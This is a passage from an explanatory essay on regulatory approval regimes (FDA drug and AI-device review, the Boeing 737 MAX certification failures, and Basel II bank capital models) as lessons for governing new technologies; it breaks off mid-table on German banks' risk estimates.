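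Economists disputed this early on, beginning with a comment by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in the same journal. One weakness is that the model rests on only 15 annual observations. Thalidomide probably also made companies and doctors more cautious, regardless of what Congress did. Peltzman's comparison with Britain is better evidence. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, which a worldwide shortage of ideas would not explain. The law very likely did reduce the number of new drugs. The 5–10% figure is much less certain, and it leaves out safety, so the benefit of any poisonings the law prevented would have to be subtracted from it.

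### The AIDS protests

People with AIDS in the 1980s could not wait long for new drugs. There was no effective treatment, and most patients died within a few years of diagnosis. Many of them were young and angry. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters, organised largely by the group ACT UP, surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. They wanted faster approval, wider access to experimental drugs and an end to trials that gave dying people placebos.

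The FDA sometimes acted quickly. In 1987 it approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in under four months, after a trial in which 19 patients on placebo and one on the drug died. But the protesters had a strong case against the general rules, and the agency changed them. In 1988 it issued special procedures for life-threatening illnesses. In 1992 it introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect measure, such as a blood count or a shrinking tumour, and confirm the benefit later.

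Fast approval greatly helped some patients. In 1996 the FDA took 42 days to approve indinavir, one of the drugs in the combinations that made HIV survivable. But an earlier fast decision misled other patients about the benefit of starting AZT early. In 1990 the agency extended its approval of AZT to infected people without symptoms, after a trial with a short follow-up. The longer Concorde trial in Europe then found that starting the drug early did not improve survival over three years.

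The protests are also an exception to the asymmetry of blame, because people with AIDS knew that delays in approving drugs could harm them, and they took their complaints to the agency.

### Did faster review make drugs less safe?

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees for reviewing their drugs. The agency used the money to hire more reviewers and promised to meet deadlines. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* describes the targets as 10 months for ordinary drugs and six for priority ones, with decisions on time in 90% of cases. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

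Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the effects of the law that funded faster drug reviews through company fees. They found that earlier access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years had been lost, and called this an "extreme upper bound". To calculate it, they attributed to the law the harm from every drug of the period that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, and assumed that those drugs had helped nobody.

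Faster review appears to do more good than harm, even if these numbers are well off. But Philipson and colleagues estimated economic gains and converted them into life years rather than counting survivors, so the benefit depends on sales being a fair guide to what a drug does for patients. Their upper bound on harm also leaves out drugs that stayed on the market, which could matter because companies rarely withdraw a drug. *How safe are new drugs?* cites an American count of 16 withdrawals among 548 new drugs, or 2.9%.

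Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, suspected that deadlines made FDA reviewers careless. In 2008 he and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems later and roughly five times the odds of being withdrawn. The FDA disagreed at once, and Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal. Because so few drugs are withdrawn, reclassifying a handful can change the result a great deal. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the question with a larger dataset and found that decisions cluster just before deadlines. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed that analysis too, in *Time Enough for Safety*.

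Approvals probably cluster just before the deadline because people tend to finish work shortly before it is due. It is harder to establish whether the deadline causes the later safety problems. A drug with worrying data takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline, and it would be more likely to cause safety problems even if the FDA had taken another six months.

Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of almost 12 years. Of these, 71 (32%) later had a serious safety action: a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a label) or a public safety notice. Only three were withdrawn. Drugs approved close to a deadline had more safety actions, as Carpenter would predict, and so did those with accelerated approval. Yet drugs reviewed in under 200 days, the shortest reviews, had fewer.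 This suggests that the FDA is quick when the evidence is clear, and that rushing to finish a difficult review is more worrying than a short review.

Safety problems were also discovered after approval in more recent cancer drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of the 52 drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020 (69%) later had some safety action, and that companies withdrew two for safety reasons. The 69% is not comparable with Downing's 32%, because most of the actions were ordinary new warnings, which Downing did not count.

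These actions do not necessarily mean that the approvals were mistakes. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a one-in-four chance of seeing at least one case. No feasible trial would find it reliably. A new warning can mean that monitoring worked, and doctors may still be right to prescribe the drug.

All this evidence is weaker than what the FDA demands from a drug company, because nobody has randomly assigned drugs to fast and slow review. *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, remarks that no product would win approval with evidence as weak as that for the FDA's own policies.

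### Where should the threshold be?

The FDA normally uses the same 2.5% for a headache pill and for a drug against pancreatic cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked what threshold would do patients the least harm. Leaving out what happens during the trial, they minimise this quantity:

Expected harm = P(useless) × α × H₁ + P(works) × β × H₂

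Here α is the chance of approving a useless drug and β the chance of rejecting one that works. H₁ is the harm done by a false approval and H₂ the harm done by a false rejection. For a given number of patients, lowering α raises β.

In an invented example, a drug for a deadly disease is as likely to work as not. Its trial is just large enough to meet the usual standard, with a 2.5% chance of approving a useless drug (α) and a 20% chance of rejecting a good one (β). Patients would lose 100 years of healthy life in total if regulators approved a useless drug with side effects, and 1,000 if they rejected a good one. The expected harm is 0.5 × 0.025 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.20 × 1,000, or about 101 years. The table compares looser thresholds for the same trial and adds a mild disease for which the two harms are swapped.

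| Threshold (α) | Good drugs rejected (β) | Years lost, deadly disease | Years lost, mild disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 20% | 101.3 | 22.5 |
| 20% | 2.5% | 22.5 | 101.3 |
| 28% | 1.3% | 20.5 | 140.7 |

For the deadly disease, the best threshold for a trial of this size is about 28%. The usual threshold of 2.5% loses almost five times as many years as that. For the mild disease, 2.5% is by far the best of the three thresholds.

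The invented numbers are close to the real ones for pancreatic cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo measured a disease's severity by adding its deaths to the years patients live with disability, then dividing by deaths plus the number of people living with the disease. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and the side effects of medical treatment scored 0.07, so missing a good drug was about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. The full model also includes harm during the trial, when some patients take a toxic drug that does not work and every extra participant delays a good drug for everyone else. Montazerhodjat and Lo use the model to set the threshold and the trial's size together.

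| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The journal version by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) gives ranges instead, 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. So 2.5% is roughly ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. The prostate cancer threshold is stricter in large part because the trial is larger. Millions of men have the disease, so it is worth enrolling enough patients to make both errors rare.

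The exact numbers are less reliable than the ranking. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that half of the drugs entering a final trial work. If only one in five did, the best threshold in the invented example would drop from 28% to about 14%. They also gave side effects the same severity for every disease, although cancer drugs are often much more toxic than others. The model also leaves out what happens after approval. An approved drug that does not work costs money and can draw patients away from better ones, and patients are reluctant to join a placebo trial of a drug they can already buy. Companies might also test less carefully if a quarter of useless drugs could pass.

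Even so, a 2.5% threshold is right for pancreatic cancer only under quite extreme assumptions. In the invented trial, where the drug has even odds of working, 2.5% is the best threshold only if a false approval does almost five times as much harm as a false rejection. That ratio is plausible for a headache pill, but very hard to defend for a disease that kills nearly everyone who has it.

### The 2026 guidance

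In January 2026 the FDA published its draft guidance on Bayesian trials. A Bayesian analysis starts from a "prior", a statement of what people knew before the trial, and updates it with the results. It gives the probability that the drug works, such as 98%, which the usual method does not provide. The FDA had accepted such analyses before. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment for a recurrent gut infection, after the company combined data from its final trial with data from an earlier one.

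The draft lets a company that uses real prior information depart from the 2.5% rule if the FDA agrees in advance. For example, the company may choose the standard of success that minimises expected loss, given how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist. This is essentially Montazerhodjat and Lo's approach. The draft is not binding and sets no thresholds for particular diseases. The FDA expects Bayesian methods to be especially useful for rare and childhood diseases, where there are few patients to enrol.

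In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek welcomed the move away from the old error rule, calling it "a major break from the past". Four other statisticians, Evans, Fleming, Janes and Dodd, worried that companies would bring in their own favourable priors and that results would rest on assumptions nobody can verify. In *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026), Gelman concedes that a bad prior can produce a bad answer, and recommends publishing the prior and showing the result without it. That would help readers spot an optimistic prior, but companies would still have an incentive to propose one, so a lot depends on whether FDA staff have the time and independence to refuse it.

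The FDA's recent conduct gives some reason for doubt. In February 2026 a senior official refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine, objecting that the company had not compared it with high-dose vaccines in older people. The agency reversed the decision about a week later. Gelman and colleagues also cite a survey of 912 applications, which found that the agency did not consistently refer to its earlier reasoning. They think explicit calculations would make its decisions more consistent. That seems right, though officials could still ignore the calculations.

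### Software that changes after clearance

Software counts as a medical device in the United States if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,247 entries in July 2025. Reuters reported at least 1,357 in February 2026, about double the number authorised by the end of 2022. Most of these products help doctors read medical images.

About 97% of them reached the market through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. The company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate, rather than prove from scratch that it is safe and effective. The two devices must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Riskier devices need full premarket approval, which is closer to the process for drugs. A new kind of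 device with moderate risk can go through a third route, called De Novo.

In 2018, the FDA used the De Novo route to authorise ContaCT, software that looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans and alerts a specialist. Later companies could compare their own stroke software with it. They typically run their software on a few hundred stored scans and report how many strokes it caught and how many false alarms it raised. They do not normally have to show that the software improves patients' recovery.

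The 510(k) route is quick and cheap, and it makes sense for a small improvement to a familiar product. But if each device differs slightly from its predicate, the tenth in the chain may have little in common with the first, and none may have gone through a proper clinical trial. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an official adviser to the US government, concluded that 510(k) was not designed to establish safety and effectiveness and recommended replacing it, but Congress kept it.

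AI adds the problem that developers want to keep improving a model after it is on sale. Under the ordinary rules, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission, which takes months. A company therefore has a reason to leave a mediocre model alone. In late 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve predetermined change control plans, and the agency issued final guidance for AI in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

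- a list of the changes that the company intends to make
- the method it will use to make and test each change, including the results that would count as a pass
- an assessment of the risks and benefits.

Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. In its plan, the company might propose to retrain the model on images from new brands of scanner. It would test each new version on 1,000 X-rays not used in training, and release the version only if it finds at least 95% of collapsed lungs and raises no more false alarms than before. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company does not need to ask again before releasing a version that passes. The plan would not cover changing the software to detect tumours as well, because that changes its intended use.

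The FDA does a single review of the company's procedure for changing the product, instead of reviewing each change. This is the most direct answer to the pacing problem that any American regulator has put into practice. But the company does the testing, and the arrangement works only for changes that can be described beforehand and measured. Changes to software that detects collapsed lungs can be measured because radiologists can usually agree on whether a lung has collapsed.

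Recalls offer some evidence on how well clearance works. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without any reported clinical validation had more recalls, which supports asking for more evidence. This does not prove that a trial would have prevented the recalls, because companies that validate their products may also be more careful in other ways. Recalls also vary in seriousness, and some can be as minor as a software patch.

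In 2026, Reuters reported that the FDA had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions or injuries involving TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, after the manufacturer added AI to it in 2021. The FDA had received eight such reports before the change. Nobody has verified these reports, and the manufacturer's current owner denies that there is credible evidence linking the AI to injuries. More surgeons may also have been using the device after the change. The FDA's reporting system does not record how often doctors use a product, so nobody can calculate the rate of malfunctions or injuries from these reports alone.

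Generative models, which write text or hold a conversation, fit this system badly. A chatbot can say almost anything, so a test set like the one for collapsed lungs covers only a small part of what it might do. A company that builds on someone else's model also may not control when that model changes. The FDA says its existing rules apply to generative models, with scrutiny that depends on the intended use and the risk. Its digital health advisers discussed such products in November 2024 and again in November 2025, when the subject was mental health. At the time of the second meeting, the agency had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health.

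In January 2026 the FDA loosened its policy on software that advises doctors. It said it would not enforce device rules against some products that give a doctor a single recommendation, as long as the doctor can check the reasoning behind it. Makers of general-purpose chatbots mostly do not market them as medical devices, so the FDA does not review them as such, even if many people describe their symptoms to them.

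## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner needs a regulator's approval before it can carry paying passengers, just as a drug needs approval before it can be sold. In the United States, that regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Flying has become so safe under this system that people who want governments to approve AI models often cite aviation as the example to follow.

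In 1959, when passenger jets were new, they had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. By 1969 the rate was below five, and it has kept falling since. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) puts the fatal accident rate for 2016–2025 at 60% below that of the previous decade, while airlines flew 22% more flights. Boeing's count of 31 fatal accidents in those ten years leaves out the June 2025 crash of Air India flight 171, which killed 260 people, because an international group had not yet categorized it. Including that crash would barely change the trend.

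The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), also counts turboprops. It reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021–2025, and eight fatal accidents with 394 deaths in 2025.

### How the system works

A manufacturer that designs a new airliner applies for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. Its engineers list the ways in which each system could fail, sort the failures by how bad the result would be, and show that the worse ones are rarer. The usual limits are roughly these:

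| Class of failure | Typical result | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A little more work for the pilots | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work, some discomfort or injury | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If the aircraft is in danger only when two such sensors fail in the same hour, and the failures are independent, the chance of danger in any given hour is 1 in 10 billion, which meets even the strictest limit. Aircraft therefore carry two or three of many components.

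Other parts of the system deal with dangers that the engineers missed. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's.

In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of near misses. The FAA pays for the program, but NASA runs it and removes the names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional mistake if the person reported it promptly. Pilots therefore have a reason to admit errors that nobody else noticed. Some recent AI laws require incident reports too.

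The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious accidents. It can't write rules or fine anyone, and it has no earlier approval to defend, so it can criticise the FAA freely. If an aircraft turns out to have a dangerous defect, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which orders every American owner of that type to fix it. Other countries usually do the same. This system depends on investigators finishing their work, and AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* describes the International Air Transport Association's concern that late investigations are holding back improvements.

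### How much of the safety comes from regulation

Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* attributes much of the improvement in aviation safety to the new technology in each generation of aircraft. Christopher Hart, who led a panel of experts from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities, says in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA's certification process played a major part. Airbus sells aircraft and the FAA convened the panel, so neither source is neutral. No country has run a modern airline industry without certification, so there is no uncertified industry to use as a comparison.

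Design certification can't explain all the differences in airlines' accident rates. In 2025 IATA's member airlines had 0.72 accidents of all kinds per million flights, against 1.32 for all airlines. They fly much the same types of aircraft, so the gap must come mostly from how airlines operate, how well their governments supervise them, and where they fly. IATA requires members to pass a safety audit, so careful airlines are more likely to be members.

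Airlines also have strong reasons of their own to avoid crashes. A crash destroys an expensive aircraft, frightens customers, brings lawsuits and endangers the pilots as well as the passengers. Crashes are impossible to overlook, so the industry learns of its mistakes quickly.

Regulation probably helps most by making everyone adopt a fix that some people already have. Before the Virginia crash, engineers had invented a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and some airlines had begun fitting it. After the crash, the FAA required it on large airliners. The engineers deserve credit for the device, but without the order some airlines would have put off buying it. Nobody knows how the credit for the whole decline should be divided.

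### What MCAS did

The Boeing 737 was first certified in 1967. In 2011, Boeing was losing orders to a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), these changes led Boeing to add the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software meant to keep the 737 MAX handling like the earlier models.

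Similar handling was worth a lot of money because it would let pilots switch from the old 737 to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and stops producing enough lift. A small vane on each side of the nose measures the angle. When the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

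In the first design, MCAS activated only in steep, high-speed turns. It needed two signals, a high angle of attack and strong g-forces, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled badly close to a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 two senior managers approved a version of MCAS that worked there too. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. An aircraft can also approach a stall in gentle, level flight, without strong g-forces, so Boeing dropped that signal. MCAS then relied on angle of attack alone, which it read from only one of the aircraft's two vanes on any given flight. The version of MCAS on Boeing's military tanker compared readings from two.

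Boeing thought one vane was enough because it had not classed a false activation as catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem in one second and respond within three more. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot could easily counter. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced these response times to FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming, and found no study to support the times. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond. The enlarged MCAS could move the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds, and it could activate again after a pilot corrected the movement.

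The reviewers also questioned Boeing's probability calculation. Boeing had to show that an MCAS failure it classed as hazardous had a probability below 1 in 10 million. It multiplied the chance of the failure by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular range of flight conditions at the time. The failure itself could then be as common as 1 in 10,000 and still meet the requirement. The reviewers thought the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests and should not have been used in this calculation.

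### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Denpasar in Indonesia with a faulty vane that a mechanic had just installed. MCAS kept pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, worked out the problem and told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that cutting the power had solved the problem.

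The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. As in Virginia in 1974, the crew had not heard about an earlier near miss.

On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on using the switches. The following month, its staff estimated that without a proper fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Its pilots used the switches, but by then the aircraft was going so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS activated again.

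The two crashes killed 346 people, and a diver died while recovering bodies from the first. By the second crash, the MAX had made roughly half a million flights, a rate of about four fatal crashes per million, close to the rate for jets in 1969. Two crashes are a small sample, but the aircraft was plainly far more dangerous than others of its time.

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. According to HSToday, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation later found that the FAA's response to the accidents had followed its process for assessing risk, though he saw room for improvement. If so, the process was poor, because an estimate of 15 further crashes should have been enough to ground the aircraft until the software was ready. Officials relied on a warning to pilots instead.

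Airlines all over the world buy Boeing's aircraft, so its designs need to be safe even when crews and mechanics make mistakes. Some commentators blamed the airlines, and Lion Air did have a bad record. The European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. But both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s.

### What Boeing knew and the FAA did not

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), for which the committee collected about 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote it, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* quotes Republican members calling it "partisan". The committee's main factual findings rest on Boeing's emails and memos. The "representatives" in this table are Boeing employees who checked the aircraft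 for the FAA.

| When | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot takes over ten seconds to respond to MCAS and calls the result "catastrophic" | Four representatives knew; the committee found no evidence that any told the FAA |
| 2013 | Staff decide to call MCAS an addition to an existing system, to avoid "greater certification and training impact" | A representative agreed; the committee found no evidence that he told the FAA |
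| 2015–16 | Representatives ask about reliance on one vane and about repeated activation | The FAA did not hear of the concerns raised in 2016 |
| March 2016 | Managers approve the stronger MCAS and, hours later, Boeing asks to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual | The officials who agreed to remove it did not know about the stronger version until after the first crash |
| 2017–18 | Boeing delivers aircraft on which an alert for disagreement between the vanes does not work | A representative knew and did not tell the FAA |

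The law did not require Boeing to share everything in the table. But Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training a new aircraft requires. A jury acquitted the only person prosecutors charged.

Some FAA staff may have been briefed on MCAS, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found the system's description scattered over several documents, so nobody at the agency could easily see all of it. Boeing had not updated some of these documents when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The reviewers thought that if the FAA's technical staff had seen the full description, they would probably have asked for a separate analysis, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a way that the regulations had never addressed.

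Because the MAX was officially a change to an old aircraft, Boeing also did not have to meet every current rule. It had to reassess the parts it changed and any others they affected, but much of the rest could stay under older standards. The FAA let Boeing omit a modern alerting system that ranks simultaneous warnings, accepting that installing one would be impractical and expensive. Such a system might have helped both crews, who faced many confusing alarms at once.

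### Why company employees do the FAA's checking

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to private individuals. A large manufacturer sets up a unit of its own engineers, who are still paid by the company but decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design meet the rules. At Boeing this unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers, and they had to cover five families of aircraft.

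The FAA first delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, then delegated more as the work went on. It initially kept the safety documents for MCAS but later handed those over too.

This arrangement was weaker than it looked because the representatives felt pressure from their employer and could not easily talk to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a whistleblower gave to the House committee, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. A representative with a concern had to try to settle it inside Boeing before taking it to the FAA.

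According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the inspector general's own review of the certification, completed in 2021, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA was still left with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash. This is in some ways more worrying than if someone had broken the rules, because it means a regulator can follow its own procedures and still approve a dangerous aircraft.

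The Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, and the FAA accepted them all. He also doubted that the FAA could yet spot the next serious problem at Boeing.

### Repairs to the aircraft and to the law

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. Its review of the redesign, which FAA (2021) summarises, dealt with both MCAS's reliance on a single vane and its repeated commands. MCAS now compares the two vanes and acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots train for it in a simulator.

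In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Among other things, it

- requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command
- gives the FAA a say over which employees may act as its representatives
- lets the FAA fine company supervisors who interfere with them
- restricts delegation of critical new design features until the FAA has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

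The law addresses most of what went wrong with MCAS. It also set a two-year deadline after which newly certified airliners would need the modern alerting system. When two more versions of the MAX were about to miss the deadline, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. The exemption may have been sensible, since pilots would otherwise have had to switch between different cockpits. But it also shows how hard it is to hold a large manufacturer to a deadline once customers have ordered the aircraft.

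On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that four bolts were missing. Boeing's workers had removed the panel at the factory so that others could repair some rivets. They kept no record of the removal, so no inspector knew to check that the bolts were back. The board blamed Boeing's training and supervision. It also faulted the FAA for failing to make Boeing correct repeated problems with its records of parts removal.

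The 2020 law mostly addressed design failures like MCAS, but the door plug blowout in January 2024 was a manufacturing failure. The FAA then limited Boeing to 38 new MAX aircraft a month, which hurt the company more than most fines would. The agency raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

In 2019 the FAA began inspecting each new MAX itself before delivery, a job it had previously left to Boeing. In September 2025 it returned part of that job to Boeing, with FAA and Boeing inspectors alternating weeks. Boeing kept its broader authority to certify on the FAA's behalf throughout, and the FAA renewed that authority in mid-2025 for three years.

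### Is delegation unavoidable?

The designers of a new flight-control system usually understand it best. Hiring 1,500 more specialists would be very expensive for the FAA, and many of them would soon know less about current designs than their former colleagues. Most aviation authorities therefore delegate certification work to manufacturers, much as bank regulators let banks use their own risk models. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not consider heavy delegation unsafe as long as the regulator stays involved. Under this system, one passenger had died on U.S. airlines in more than ten years.

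The findings on the MAX support the claim about expertise. Boeing's staff noticed the slow reaction, the single vane and the repeated activation before the aircraft entered service. An FAA engineer might never have thought to ask about them. But the FAA benefited little from this knowledge, because those staff worked for a company that stood to lose money if the answers were bad. Delegation gives a regulator access to a company's expertise only if the company's experts can report problems to the regulator.

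The FAA would not have solved everything by doing more of the work itself. It wrote the guidance behind the four-second assumption, accepted the old alerting system and agreed to take MCAS out of the manual. The reviewers believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. That seems likely, but the reviewers knew which system to look at, whereas in 2016 the same 24 engineers would have had to pick it out from everything else that was new on the aircraft.

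The FAA has good reason to delegate routine checks, but it should not delegate nearly everything. It needs enough engineers of its own to decide which items are critical and to notice when a minor one has become dangerous. It delegated review of the MCAS documents to Boeing without understanding how MCAS had changed. A few dozen additional experienced engineers at the FAA might have made a difference, and hiring them would be much easier than replacing Boeing's 1,500.

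Keeping the representatives independent looks harder. In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing a total of $3.1 million, a small fraction of the price of one aircraft, for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, well after the new law. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off a MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the representative had judged that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

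## Bank capital rules and diesel emissions tests

Large banks, like Boeing, do part of their regulator's checking. They estimate the risk of their own loans, and those estimates determine how much capital they need. Carmakers, by contrast, had to pass a standard laboratory test to sell a diesel car. Firms in both industries gamed the measure, meeting the requirement without achieving its purpose. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people have something to gain from the result.

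### How a bank gains by reporting less risk

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses first. If a bank funds a $100 loan with $4 of capital and $96 of deposits, it can lose $3 on the loan and still repay its depositors. Governments insure deposits and tend to rescue large banks, so the owners have reason to put in little of their own money and leave the public with the rest of the risk. Regulators therefore set a minimum level of capital.

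The minimum capital a bank must hold depends on how risky its loans are. The bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight, adds up the results and holds a percentage of the total as capital, which is 8% in the basic version. A loan of 100 with a risk weight of 50% needs 100 × 0.50 × 0.08 = 4 of capital. If the bank can justify a weight of 35%, the same loan needs only 2.8. The bank can then free 1.2 of capital or use the original 4 to support a loan of about 143. The borrower is no safer, and if the bank holds only 2.8 against the original loan, a loss of 3 would leave it insolvent.

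The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed on the first international standard for bank capital in 1988. Basel I was 30 pages long and had five risk weights, from zero to 100%. Loans to safe and risky companies got the same weight, so a bank could lend to a risky company at a higher interest rate without holding extra capital.

Basel II, agreed in 2004, was an attempt to fix this. A bank could stay with a standard approach, in which most unsecured loans to companies had a weight of 100%, or use its own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A formula then turned that probability into a risk weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimated how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. The committee set capital requirements slightly lower for banks that used their own models, to reward them for investing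 in better risk management. Supervisors had to approve every model, and many banks had more than 100.

### What German banks reported

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines what happened in Germany after it introduced Basel II in 2007, using the central bank's register of large business loans from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted their own models, but those 45 accounted for about half of the loans.

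Supervisors approved the 45 banks' models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new approach and others still under the old one. It had to estimate default probabilities for both groups, but only the estimates for loans under the new approach affected its capital.

Suppose a toolmaker borrows from two of these banks. One has moved its loan to the new approach, and the other is waiting for approval. Both estimate the chance that the toolmaker will default within a year, so their estimates should match on average. Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company in the same year and found that the estimates were 22 to 29% lower when they determined the bank's required capital. For a typical unsecured loan of 100, that reduced the required capital from about 6 to 5.2.

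The low estimates were also wrong. On average, the banks estimated a 1.8% chance of default for loans under the new approach, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of these loans defaulted each year. For loans under the old approach, the average estimate was 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% defaulted. The banks underestimated default risk most for the borrowers they rated safest, where the formula reduces required capital the most for a slightly lower estimate.

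| Chance of default that the bank reported | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital per 100, from the bank's estimate | Capital per 100, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 times as many | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 times | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 times | 6.7 | 9.4 |
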